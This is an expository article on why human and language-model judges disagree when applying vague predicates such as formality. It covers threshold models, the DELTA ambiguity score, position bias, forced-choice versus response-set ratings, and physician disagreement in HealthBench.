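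Degree theorists say that a text can be formal to a degree between 0 and 1. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who belongs to the set of tall people to degree 0.8. If an email is formal to degree 0.5, a judge who must answer yes or no has to round up or down. A yes also hides the difference between a text at 0.6 and a text at 1.

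These differences matter to a researcher who wants "correct" labels to grade judges against. For an epistemicist, a borderline text has a correct label that nobody can check. For a supervaluationist, it has no correct label, and for a degree theorist, the correct label is a number. None of these views gives reason to think that a judge outvoted on a borderline text was careless. The mathematician Émile Borel had reached a similar view by 1907. Égré reports that Borel considered questions about whether "heap" applies "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer".

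Philosophers still disagree about whether yes and no are both acceptable answers in a borderline case. Égré describes vague words as leaving room for "permissible disagreement", which would make both acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness gives an argument against this. Someone who spells the word "judgment" loses no confidence on learning that "judgement" is also correct, but someone who believes that a ferry is seaworthy should lose confidence on learning that it is a borderline case. The argument is persuasive where somebody will act on the label, as with the ferry, and it favours letting judges answer "unclear". However, the boundary between clear and unclear cases is also vague, like the boundary between day and twilight.

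Some texts are borderline only because the judge lacks context. "Great, another meeting" may or may not be sarcastic, and the rest of the conversation might show which. It is worth giving judges more context before concluding that the word "sarcastic" is too vague.

### The threshold model

A simple statistical model predicts how often two judges will disagree, which the philosophical theories don't do. It describes only the answers people give, so it works whichever theory is right. Égré traces the idea to Borel.

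Suppose every text has a degree $d$ of formality on a scale from 0 to 100. Each judge has a threshold, and says yes if $d$ is above it. Thresholds differ from judge to judge, and the model assumes that they follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean $m$ and spread (standard deviation) $s$. The chance that a randomly chosen judge says yes is the chance that this judge's threshold lies below $d$:

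$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d-m}{s}\right)$$

$\Phi$ gives the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of a point. If the average threshold is 50 and the spread is 10, half the judges say yes to a text at 50 and 84% say yes to a text at 60. The share of yeses rises with $d$ in a smooth S-shaped curve. If every judge had the same threshold, the share would jump from 0 to 1 at that threshold.

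Two judges disagree if the first says yes and the second says no, which has probability $p(1-p)$, or the other way round, which has the same probability. The chance of disagreement is therefore

$$2p(1-p)$$

| Distance of the text from the average threshold | Share of judges in the majority | Chance that two judges disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Half a spread | 69% | 0.43 |
| One spread | 84% | 0.27 |
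| Two spreads | 98% | 0.04 |
| Three spreads | 99.9% | 0.003 |

Gwet's AC1 uses the same expression as its baseline for chance agreement, but $p$ here is for a single text, while in AC1 it is the average share of yeses across a whole collection.

The model explains how the same predicate can look reliable in one study and unreliable in another. Suppose a collection has only clear cases, half of them two spreads above the average threshold and half two spreads below. Judges will agree on about 96% of the texts, and with many judges Krippendorff's alpha will be about 0.91. Now suppose a second collection has half its texts at the average threshold, a quarter one spread above it and a quarter one spread below. The same judges, applying the same word with the same care, will agree on about 62% of these texts, and alpha will be about 0.23. Both collections have equal numbers of yeses and noes,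 so the base rate doesn't explain the difference.

High overall agreement can hide disagreement on borderline texts. Suppose 94 of 100 texts lie three spreads below the threshold and the other 6 lie exactly on it, the same proportions as in the AILuminate safety sample that Messing studied. Judges would agree about 97% of the time overall, but on the 6 borderline texts they would agree no more often than if they tossed coins.

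An agreement figure also can't show why judges disagree. Judges whose thresholds have a spread of 10 points disagree exactly as much about texts 10 points from their average threshold as judges with a spread of 5 do about texts 5 points away. The first group is less uniform, while the second has harder texts. Telling these explanations apart requires giving both groups the same texts or measuring $d$ independently.

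Researchers can also ask people for their thresholds directly. In *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* (Lipkin, Wong and colleagues, 2023), people set a slider to show how strong a player in an imaginary tug-of-war must be for descriptions such as "Jack is strong" to fit. An older OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, gave a distribution of thresholds similar to people's for "strong" but not for "weak".

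The weakest part of the model is its assumption that all judges use a single scale. If one judge goes by grammar and another by how distant the tone is, a text has two values of $d$, and no choice of thresholds will make the set of texts one judge accepts contain the set the other accepts.

### People who change their own answers

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, provided the best-known evidence that blurred category boundaries lead people to contradict their own earlier judgments as well as each other's. They asked 30 students in two sessions whether each of 540 things belonged to a category, such as whether an apple is a fruit. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, and they gave the same answers both times. On intermediate items such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their own answers between sessions.

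Verheyen, White and Égré (2019) report in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* that, on average, 17% of answers differed from the majority's, and that students changed 12% of their answers after a month. According to an account quoted in *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, students changed their minds on 22% of the intermediate items but on fewer than 3% of the clearest ones. General inattention would have affected the clear items too, so it can't explain the pattern.

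The two overall figures also show that some of the disagreement came from stable differences between students. If every student drew a new threshold from the same pool each time, asking one student twice would be like asking two different students. When a share $p$ of students give one answer to a question, two answers would then differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never smaller than the share in the minority. Since 17% of answers were in the minority, students would have changed at least 17% of their answers, but they changed only 12%. The gap was wider in a 2006 replication by James Hampton and others, where 19% of answers were in the minority and 10% changed.

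Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed the 1978 data to check how the chance of a yes varied with an item's typicality, as rated by a separate group of students. The chance rose with typicality roughly as a threshold model predicts, but there were systematic exceptions. Looking like a member of the category tended to raise an item's typicality rating, while its underlying nature had more influence on the yes-or-no decision. Something similar may happen with texts. For example, judges might decide that a parody of a lawyer's letter isn't formal, even though it has all the surface features of formality.

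Verheyen and colleagues tested whether people change what they are looking for when they judge the same items again. Psychologists had usually assumed that people who change an answer have only become stricter or more lenient. Sixty students judged 132 items twice, a month apart, and changed 16% of their answers for established categories such as sports and 19% for improvised ones such as things to rescue from a burning house. Only eight items, including goldfish, tennis and hammer, got the same answer from every student both times. The model that sorts people by criterion put 73% of the students in a different group the second time for at least one category. That figure is probably too high for categories in general, because Verheyen and colleagues chose categories on which people were already known to use different criteria.

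All these studies used the names of things. A passage of text gives a judge more information, but also more features to weigh differently from one month to the next. Having one person label all the texts removes disagreement between judges from the data, but the label on a borderline text may still depend on when that person read it.

### Intensity words and a model's numbers

Language models can be far more repeatable than people in using a vague word. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) tested this in May 2026 with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The model turned instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" into a percentage of the architects' time. Tabach tried ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", and ran each version 30 times.

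At the lowest randomness setting, the ten words produced only five different typical answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all produced 50% in every run. "Moderately" produced a typical answer of 45%, lower than "slightly", while "drastically" and "dramatically" produced 70%. The model's answers roughly followed the order of the words' strength but mostly didn't distinguish between the weaker words. Giving the same answer for "slightly" in every run therefore doesn't show that the model had a precise meaning for the word.

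When the instruction included the starting point, it mattered more than the choice of word. Near 0%, strong words led to much larger increases than weak ones. At 75%, the typical answer was 80% for all ten words. At 89%, the model made small increases for the weaker words but did not act in any of the 30 runs for "considerably", "substantially" or "significantly". For "drastically", it acted in 28 of 30 runs and usually went to about 91%.

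Some dependence on the starting point is reasonable, because 89% leaves little room for a large increase. People also adjust their use of vague words to the situation. Kenneweg and colleagues note that someone can say "I just celebrated my birthday" days afterwards, but "I just brushed my teeth" only minutes afterwards. In the threshold model, $m$ therefore depends on what the judge compares the text with. An email may be formal for a message between friends but casual for a letter to a court, and a judge who doesn't know which comparison to make has to choose one.

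Tabach tested one model on one artificial task and had no human results for comparison. People might also treat "slightly" and "marginally" as synonyms. Tabach also didn't test an instruction without an intensity word, so 50% may be this model's usual response to any request for more. The task called for numbers rather than yes-or-no labels, so the results can't provide an error rate for model judges.

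### DELTA, a score for disputed rules

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, turn the chance of disagreement into a score for written rules, called DELTA. The rule plays the part of the predicate, and the items are concrete cases to which it might apply. Each rater answers two questions about every case, whether the rule permits it and whether the rule prohibits it. If $q$ is 1 for a yes to the first question and $q'$ is 1 for a yes to the second, the rater's judgment is

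$$x = \frac{q + (1-q')}{2}$$

This is 1 for "permitted", 0 for "prohibited" and one half if the rater gives the same answer to both questions. The score for a case depends on the average judgment $\bar{x}$ of all the raters:

$$D = 4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})$$

This is $2p(1-p)$ multiplied by 2 so that it runs from 0 to 1. A rule's DELTA score is the average of $D$ over all cases.

The score for each case splits exactly into two parts. With $\ell$ raters,

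$$4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x}) = \frac{4}{\ell}\sum_{k=1}^{\ell} x_k(1-x_k) \;+\; 4\,\mathrm{Var}(x)$$

The first part measures indecision within raters, and only judgments of one half contribute to it. The second measures how much raters differ from each other. If four of ten raters say a case is permitted, two say it is prohibited and four give it one half, the average is 0.6 and the score is 0.96, of which 0.40 comes from indecision and 0.56 from differences between raters. A score of 1 could come entirely from indecision, if all ten raters gave one half, or entirely from differences between raters, if five said "permitted" and five said "prohibited".

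A judgment of one half doesn't always mean that the rater is unsure. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, the rule is "students cannot use AI for their homework" and a student uses AI to quiz herself on the course material. A rater may be quite certain that the rule neither permits nor prohibits this. Thirty such raters would agree completely, and the case would still get the highest possible score. Dong and colleagues defend this by arguing that a rule has failed to determine the outcome whether its readers are unsure or divided. That makes sense for someone drafting a rule, but it means DELTA doesn't distinguish vague instructions from instructions that don't address the case. The part of DELTA that measures differences between raters may also reflect their taste or politics, if people tend to read a rule as prohibiting what they dislike.

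Dong and colleagues usually replace the human raters with a language model that plays people with different backgrounds and views. To check this substitution, they wrote 20 university policies on speech, ranging from a narrow ban on inciting lawless action to "The university affirms its commitment to truth". They paraphrased 20 real campus controversies as cases. Thirty Americans, split evenly among Democrats, Republicans and independents, judged each policy. The rank correlation between the simulated and human scores was 0.48, where 1 would mean that both put the policies in the same order.

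That is moderate support for the simulation from a single subject. A standard approximation that treats the 20 policies as a random sample gives a range of about 0.05 to 0.76 for the correlation. The simulation still did much better than asking a model how ambiguous each policy was, and better than a dictionary measure of how concrete the words were.

In another test, Dong and colleagues wrote ten policies that sounded vague but should produce agreement, and ten that sounded exact but contained a term that divides people. DELTA with simulated raters scored the first ten as the least ambiguous. A model that rated the wording directly ranked the policies in nearly the reverse order. Dong and colleagues designed the test to expose this weakness in direct rating and used simulated raters, so it can't show how often real rules have misleading wording of this kind. It does show that how vague a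 sentence sounds can be a poor guide to how much people disagree when they apply it.

DELTA scores depend on the cases and the raters, for the same reason that alpha fell from 0.91 to 0.23 between the two invented collections. Dong and colleagues therefore use them only to compare rules that the same kinds of raters have applied to the same cases. They leave open whether a high score predicts real disputes. As evidence that a score can do so, they cite work by Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal, who had a language model score prediction-market contracts (bets on future events) against a checklist for clarity. Given one contract that later ended in dispute and one that didn't, the scores would correctly identify the disputed one about three times in four.

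## Yes-or-no questions, scales and comparisons

A researcher who wants to know how formal some emails are can ask judges whether each email is formal, ask them to rate its formality from 1 to 5, or show them two emails and ask which is more formal. Judges who agree on one of these questions can disagree on another.

### Thresholds in each kind of question

In the threshold model, a judge says yes if a text's degree of formality, from 0 to 100, is above that judge's own threshold. A yes-or-no question therefore needs one threshold. A five-point scale needs four, one between each pair of neighboring ratings. A comparison doesn't need a threshold, so a strict judge and a lenient judge can both see that an email at 55 is more formal than one at 45.

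Suppose judges' thresholds average 50, with a spread of 10. Two judges then have a 43% chance of disagreeing about whether the email at 55 is formal, and the same chance for the email at 45. But if judges perceive the degree of formality the same way, they will all agree about which email is more formal.

Real judges don't read so exactly. If each judge's impression of each email is off by a random amount with a spread of 5, two judges have a 14% chance of disagreeing about the comparison and a 44% chance of disagreeing about the yes-or-no question. For two emails only one point apart, however, the chance of disagreeing about the comparison is 49%. Comparisons also have borderline cases, which are pairs of similar texts and can occur anywhere on the scale.

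Scales give judges more places to differ than yes-or-no questions do. Suppose the four thresholds on a five-point scale average 20, 40, 60 and 80, and a strict judge sets all four higher by the same amount. Without the random errors, two judges have a 73% chance of giving an email at 40 the same yes-or-no label, because it is well below the average threshold of 50. On the five-point scale, the email is at an average threshold, and the judges have only a 46% chance of giving it the same rating. Most of these disagreements are by one step, though, and the chance of a larger one is about 4%.

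Comparisons don't produce a count. Knowing that one email is more formal than another doesn't show whether either is formal, so comparisons alone can't support a statement like "30% of these emails are formal". One workaround is to compare every email with the same reference email. This gives all the judges a shared threshold, but the resulting percentage depends on the reference email, and a more formal one would lower it.

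### Two emails that are formal in different ways

So far, the examples have treated formality as a single quantity. Two invented emails show what happens when it isn't.

- Email A: "I'd be most grateful if you'd furnish the requisite documentation prior to Friday's meeting, as we can't proceed without it."
- Email B: "Please send me the papers before the meeting on Friday. We cannot start without them."

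Email A has formal vocabulary but three contractions. Email B has plain vocabulary, no contractions and strictly correct grammar. Suppose two judges agree completely about these features, and their scores out of 10 for each email's vocabulary and grammar would match. They disagree only about how much each feature counts towards formality.

| | Email A | Email B |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 8 | 3 |
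| Grammar | 5 | 9 |
| Overall, if vocabulary has 60% of the weight | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| Overall, if vocabulary has 30% of the weight | 5.9 | 7.2 |

If $w$ is the weight on vocabulary, Email A's lead is $5w - 4(1-w) = 9w - 4$. A judge will call Email A more formal if $w$ is above 4/9 and Email B more formal if it is below. Two judges with weights on opposite sides of 4/9 will give opposite answers, even though neither is using a threshold for formality and neither has misread anything.

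The same two judges could agree on a yes-or-no question. If each counts anything above 5 as formal, they will both say that the two emails are formal. Comparisons are therefore not always more reliable. They remove disagreements about strictness, but they can reveal disagreements about weights that a yes-or-no question would have hidden.

How judges weight the dimensions doesn't matter if one email is ahead on all of them. With two unrelated dimensions, one of two randomly chosen texts will be ahead on both about half the time. With five, one will be ahead on all of them only one time in 16. The dimensions of formality are probably related, since people who write "requisite" tend to avoid contractions, so judges should find real pairs easier to compare than these figures suggest. A broad predicate such as "is better written" may involve more dimensions that conflict.

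Majority voting doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhong and colleagues defined "more $s$" by a majority vote on each pair, but such votes may not add up to a ranking. Suppose three judges rank emails A, B and C, and each goes by a different dimension:

- Vocabulary: A, B, C
- Grammar: B, C, A
- Greeting: C, A, B

Two of the three judges consider email A more formal than B, two consider B more formal than C, and two consider C more formal than A. Each comparison has a majority winner, but no email beats both of the others. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox.

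### How closely people and a model agree on formality

*A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) puts published agreement between human raters of formality at about 0.5 to 0.7, citing a 2016 study of online writing by Ellie Pavlick and Joel Tetreault. That range suggests that even people agree only moderately about formality.

Kialy and colleagues collected newer figures while testing a way to make a language model write more or less casually by altering its internal activity. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024, rate the formality of the resulting texts in nine languages on a scale from 0 to 1. To check these ratings, they had one fluent speaker of each of four languages rate 30 texts in that language. For English and Hebrew, they also reported how closely two people agreed on the same texts.

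The table gives the correlations, with approximate 95% ranges that treat the 30 texts as a random sample.

| Language | Model and person | 95% range | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.80 | 0.62 to 0.90 | Not reported |
| English | 0.77 | 0.56 to 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Hebrew | 0.47 | 0.14 to 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.37 | 0.01 to 0.64 | Not reported |

Thirty texts are enough to show that the model and the English speaker were responding to much of the same thing. They show little about Russian, where the true correlation could be anywhere from close to zero to as high as the human figure for Hebrew. Narrowing that range to about ±0.10 would take nearly 300 texts.

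Chance in the choice of texts probably doesn't fully explain the gap between English and Russian. If the true correlations were equal, a gap this large would occur only about one time in 50. The model may be worse at judging Russian, the one Russian speaker may have had unusual standards, or the Russian texts may have varied less in formality, which would lower the correlation. A second Russian speaker rating the same texts would have helped distinguish these explanations.

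Kialy and colleagues conclude that the model's agreement with people is within the range of agreement between people. This is reasonable for English, where 0.77 is close to 0.81. In Hebrew, the model did worse than a second person, but the sample is too small to tell whether the difference is real. The Russian figure is below even the older range of 0.5 to 0.7.

A correlation can also hide a constant difference in strictness. That doesn't seem to have been a serious problem here, because the model's average score was within 0.10 of the person's in every language. Similar averages don't rule out other errors, such as rating formal texts too low and casual ones too high. The model also rated texts in batches of 20, so it may have scored each text partly by comparison with the others in its batch.

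These correlations can be converted into agreement on the other two kinds of question. Suppose each judge calls the more formal half of the texts "formal", and the two judges' scores follow a joint bell curve with correlation $r$. Their labels will then match on a share of texts equal to

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This is 78% for the English correlation and 62% for the Russian one, compared with 50% by chance. The same formula gives the probability that the two judges put a random pair of texts in the same order, so comparisons have no advantage over labels here. This is because each judge calls exactly half the texts formal, which removes any difference in strictness. If one judge called 70% of the texts formal and the other 30%, their labels would match less often, but their comparisons would not change.

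### When the order of the texts changes the answer

When comparing two texts, a judge may favour whichever comes first or whichever comes second. Norman and colleagues tested this by showing model judges each pair of MT-Bench answers in both orders. They define position bias as the absolute difference between 0.5 and the share of verdicts won by the answer in a given position. It is 0 for a judge with no preference for either position and 0.5 for one that always chooses the first answer.

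Position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Larger and newer models tended to have less, but there were exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 0.125, and GPT-5.4 had 0.083 although it is much newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the figures may not apply to the same models with full reasoning.

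Taken literally, 0.192 means that one position won about 69% of Qwen's verdicts. But in the same paper, Qwen changed its verdict on only 18.9% of pairs when the answers swapped places, which suggests a smaller imbalance. If a judge always picks a winner, each position gets one win on every pair where the verdict stays the same, so one position could win at most 59% of all verdicts. Unless Qwen also called many ties, 0.192 is probably the gap between the two positions' shares of wins, 59% and 41%, rather than the distance from one half. If the other models' figures have the same problem, the models' ranking by bias would still hold.

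Qwen also gave very consistent answers when Norman and colleagues ran the same comparisons several times. It scored 0.992 for agreement with itself, the highest of the judges they tested this way, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988. A judge that always chose the first answer would agree with itself perfectly, so repeating a question in the same order can't reveal position bias. This explains the combination of high consistency and strong position bias, which Norman and colleagues call a paradox.

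A low position bias can also hide frequent changes of verdict. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 0.020, yet it changed its verdict on 18.1% of pairs when the order changed, almost as often as Qwen. Some changes favoured the first position and others the second, so they nearly cancelled out. Some were probably random, since MiniMax was less consistent than Qwen even when the order stayed the same. Anyone who relies on individual verdicts should therefore check how often they change as well as the average bias.

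Order often mattered more when the comparison was harder. Llama 3.3 70B changed 8% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench, where the task is to recognise which answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%, while the rate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was very good at JudgeBench, fell from 4% to 2%. This fits the idea that position matters most when a judge can't tell which answer is better. If so, order effects for "is more formal" should be largest for emails of similar formality and for pairs like Emails A and B.

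The usual remedy is to ask whether the first text is more formal than the second, then swap the texts and ask again. The swap formula that Zhong and colleagues used counts a yes as 1 and a no as 0, subtracts the second answer from the first, adds 1 and halves the result. To see why this works, suppose that without any position bias the model would call text $x_1$ more formal than text $x_0$ with probability $q$. Suppose also that being in the first position adds $b$ to either text's chance of winning. On average, the model then says yes with probability $q+b$ when $x_1$ is first, and $1-q+b$ when $x_0$ is first. The formula gives

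$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big((q+b) - (1-q+b) + 1\big) = q$$

The bias $b$ cancels out. In practice the cancellation won't be exact, because the advantage of being first probably differs from pair to pair. For example, it can't add 0.1 to a probability that is already 0.95.

A pair gets a result of one half whenever the verdict depends on the order of the two texts. Zhong and colleagues averaged the results over 400 random pairs to measure how well a description separated two collections, and a few halves do little harm to such an average. But a half gives no verdict on a particular pair. Someone who needs one can record a tie or ask another judge, but asking the same model again in both orders may only produce another half.

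### Choosing one answer or every reasonable answer

A judge who thinks either of two answers would be reasonable usually has to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this format forced choice and compares it with a response set, in which the judge marks every reasonable answer. For the question "Is this email formal?", a judge has two options under forced choice (yes or no) and three with a response set (only yes, only no, or both).

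In the threshold model, a response set gives each judge a band instead of a single threshold. An email above the band is formal, one below it isn't, and inside the band either answer seems reasonable to the judge. Under forced choice, the judge must still pick yes or no for an email inside the band, and the answer doesn't show that the email was in the band.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (preprint, 2025) models the information lost when judges must answer yes or no. Suppose 60% of judges say yes to an email. At least three different groups of judges could produce that figure.

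| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only yes is reasonable | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Only no is reasonable | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Both are reasonable | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Share of "both" judges who pick yes when forced | – | 25% | 50% |
| Forced-choice yes | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Accept yes as reasonable | 60% | 90% | 100% |

Group 1 is divided over whether the email is formal. Everyone in Group 3 accepts that it could reasonably count as formal, and most would also accept that it could reasonably count as not formal. The two groups give identical forced-choice answers, and Guerdan and colleagues show that infinitely many other groups would give the same ones. Collecting more forced-choice answers would make the 60% estimate more precise but wouldn't reveal which group had produced it.

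The missing information can be expressed as one number. Let $p$ be the share of judges who choose yes, and let $\beta$ be the chance that a judge who chose no would also have accepted yes. The share who accept yes is then

$$p + \beta(1-p)$$

In the table, $\beta$ is 0 for Group 1, 0.75 for Group 2 and 1 for Group 3.

Yes-or-no questions can mislead researchers who use human answers to test a model judge. Suppose a person and a model both think that either answer is reasonable for an email. If the person picks yes and the model picks no, the test counts a disagreement although they have the same view. If instead the person thinks that only yes is reasonable, and the model accepts both but picks yes, the test counts a full agreement although their views differ.

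Guerdan and colleagues examined the consequences on 11 rating tasks using nine commercial language models. The tasks covered properties such as fluency, relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, but not formality. They gave each model each item ten times in each format to estimate how it chose when both answers seemed reasonable. For fluency, the estimates of $\beta$ ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models, so the models differed widely in how they resolved the same kind of uncertainty.

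For each of several measures, including kappa and alpha, they then selected the model that agreed best with people. They tested each selected model on deciding which outputs to block and on estimating what share of outputs has some property. Models selected by forced-choice agreement did up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

On one task, the format didn't change the outcome, as the model with the best kappa also had the smallest error in the estimated share. On fluency, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the smallest error, but GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on a forced-choice measure that compares the full distribution of a model's answers with people's. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have increased the error in the estimated share of fluent outputs by 28 percentage points. Even if Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no error, GPT-3.5 Turbo would then estimate a true share of 50% as 78% or 22%.

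The main weakness of these experiments is that they did not use real human response sets. The existing datasets contained only people's forced-choice ratings, so Guerdan and colleagues constructed response sets by trying different values of $\beta$ within the range they had estimated for the models. They also kept $\beta$ the same for every item in a task, although a judge who says no to a chatty message is surely less likely to accept yes than one who says no to a borderline email. The experiments show that the format can change which model looks best, but not how often this would happen with real human response sets.

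Their standard for a good judge also depends on response sets. This makes sense if the aim is to find every output that somebody could reasonably consider toxic. It is less clearly right for predicting what a human moderator would do, since they must either block a message or let it through. A forced choice between those two actions may be a better test of that.

For new studies, Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option and telling judges to use it whenever both yes and no are reasonable. This recovers the information in a response set if judges follow the instruction. Judges then have to place two boundaries, one between yes and maybe and one between maybe and no. For comparisons, Guerdan and colleagues recommend a "tie" option with an equally clear definition. Without that definition, a judge might use "tie" for two equally formal emails but not for Emails A and B, where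 the answer depends on what the judge counts as formal.

Researchers who already have forced-choice ratings don't need to collect them all again as response sets. In the experiments, ratings in both formats for 100 items were enough to estimate how forced choices related to response sets, and the models selected this way did almost as well as those selected with complete response sets. However, those 100 human response sets were simulated too, and real people may need more time for each item when they have to consider every possible answer.

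## How people and models compare as judges

Agreement between a model and a person is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. A model that matches people 75% of the time may be a poor judge of a predicate on which people agree 98% of the time, but a good judge of a predicate on which they agree only 70% of the time.

### Physicians grading medical answers

HealthBench is an OpenAI benchmark for chatbot answers to health questions. Physicians read a conversation and an answer, then decided whether the answer met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of cases, so a disagreement usually means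 one yes and one no.

Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in the yes-or-no labels into three parts.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 81.8% |

The physician share reflects how much physicians differ in how often they say yes, whatever they are grading. It is equivalent to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in their rates of yes, so two randomly chosen physicians would differ by about 7 points on average. If they differed only in strictness, they would disagree only when the stricter one said no and the other said yes, which would be about 7% of cases. They actually disagreed on about 22%, so most disputes must have another cause. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the dispute rate fell by only 0.06 points.

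These physicians differed much less in strictness than the models that scored earnings calls for Boustanifar and Mansouri, where differences in the models' overall level made up a third of the variation. This may be partly because those models used graded scales.

The criterion share reflects how some criteria are easier to meet than others. The criterion explains much less of the variation in whether physicians disagree, between 3.6% and 6.9% depending on the method. A low percentage is almost inevitable when the outcome is whether two people happened to give different answers about one case, so it doesn't mean the criterion has a negligible effect. A share of 3.9% is compatible with physicians disagreeing on 14% of cases under one fairly typical criterion and 31% under another.

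### What the remainder contains

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remainder as two kinds of noise, using terms from a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Pattern noise is one physician's particular reaction to a particular case. Occasion noise is the difference between a physician's answer today and the answer the same physician would give next week. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate the two. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time, which suggests that occasion noise could be large.

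The remainder also includes variation that isn't disagreement between physicians, because the statistical model has terms for the physician and the criterion but none for the case. If two physicians both accept one answer and both reject another under the same criterion, the difference between those answers goes into the remainder.

The rate of disputes can be used to estimate roughly how much of the remaining 81.8% is disagreement over particular cases. When pairs of yes-or-no labels differ on 22% of cases, the variance within cases is half of that, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement accounts for about 61% of it. Subtracting the 2.4% for strictness leaves about 58 points of disagreement over particular cases. The other 23 or so points are differences between answers that the physicians agreed about. Disagreement is still the largest part, but treating the whole 81.8% as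 noise overstates it.

Borgohain and Mariathas had little success predicting which cases physicians would disagree about. Medical specialty made almost no difference. A model using simple features such as the length of the answer did only slightly better than chance, and one using numerical summaries of the full text did no better than chance. Disagreement may depend on how a particular answer fits a particular criterion, which can't be judged by reading either one alone.

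### Missing context and medical uncertainty

One feature did make a clear difference. For part of the dataset, physicians had separately marked what kind of uncertainty each health question involved.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

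Missing information more than doubled the odds of a dispute, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. This may seem odd, since you would expect doctors to disagree most where medicine has no settled answer.

Physicians may disagree about a chatbot's answer because they imagine different situations when the question leaves out a fact. In an invented example, a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child but doesn't mention the child's weight. One physician imagines a ten-year-old and accepts the answer, while another imagines a toddler and rejects it. If the question is instead which of two treatments is better, and trials haven't settled it, both physicians have the same facts and can agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty.

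Borgohain and Mariathas didn't ask physicians what they had imagined, so this mechanism is plausible but untested. The criteria may also explain part of the gap. The group of criteria about seeking context had the highest dispute rate, 30.0%, and questions with missing context may have more of those criteria.

They stress that the type of uncertainty explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. As with the criteria, the difference still matters in practice. If adding the missing information brought the 28.0% down to the level of the other questions, disputes in this part of the dataset would fall by nearly a third.

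Disagreement between physicians also limits how well any judge can score. Physicians matched each other on about 78% of HealthBench cases. When two physicians disagree, any verdict matches one and contradicts the other, so no judge could match a randomly chosen physician on more than about 89% of cases. A judge that scored between 78% and 89% would agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other, but it could do so just by giving the answer most physicians would give, without knowing more medicine than they do.

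### Fourteen predicates from political science

Nakamura and colleagues compared people and models most directly. The three authors and 13 language models applied the same codebooks to the same texts, 100 for each of the 14 predicates. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, a small model from 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both from 2026.

The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the three people. The last column follows from their published pairwise agreement, because three people who answer yes or no either all agree or split two to one.

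| Predicate | Alpha | Texts on which all three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 98 |
| Taxes | 0.75 | 90 |
| Fiscal policy | 0.73 | 82 |
| Finance | 0.64 | 79 |
| Moral rhetoric | 0.46 | 77 |
| Climate security | 0.43 | 81 |
| Gun control | 0.41 | 58 |
| Western dysfunction | 0.39 | 83 |
| Fund allocation | 0.38 | 78 |
| Commercial issues | 0.37 | 85 |
| Art of rulership | 0.36 | 63 |
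| Adversary domestic politics | 0.27 | 46 |
| Smoking ban enforcement | 0.22 | 55 |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 30 |

All three coders agreed on 30 texts for emotive rhetoric, about as many as expected by chance. The predicates near the top mostly name a subject or a recognisable act. Gun control is also a subject, but the coders split on 42 of its 100 texts. Low base rates reduce some of the other alphas, such as the 0.37 for commercial issues, where all three coders agreed on 85 texts.

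Nakamura and colleagues divided the studies into the seven with the highest human alphas and the seven with the lowest.

| | People with each other | Models with people, except Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven higher-agreement studies | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven lower-agreement studies | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

In the lower-agreement studies, every model except Mistral 7B agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with each other. This doesn't mean the models are better coders, because a model can do well by giving the popular answer, like the imagined judge of medical answers. Grouping the studies by human agreement also favors the models. A study could land in the lower half partly because its three people happened to agree badly on its 100 texts, and such chance disagreement lowers the human figure more than the model figure.

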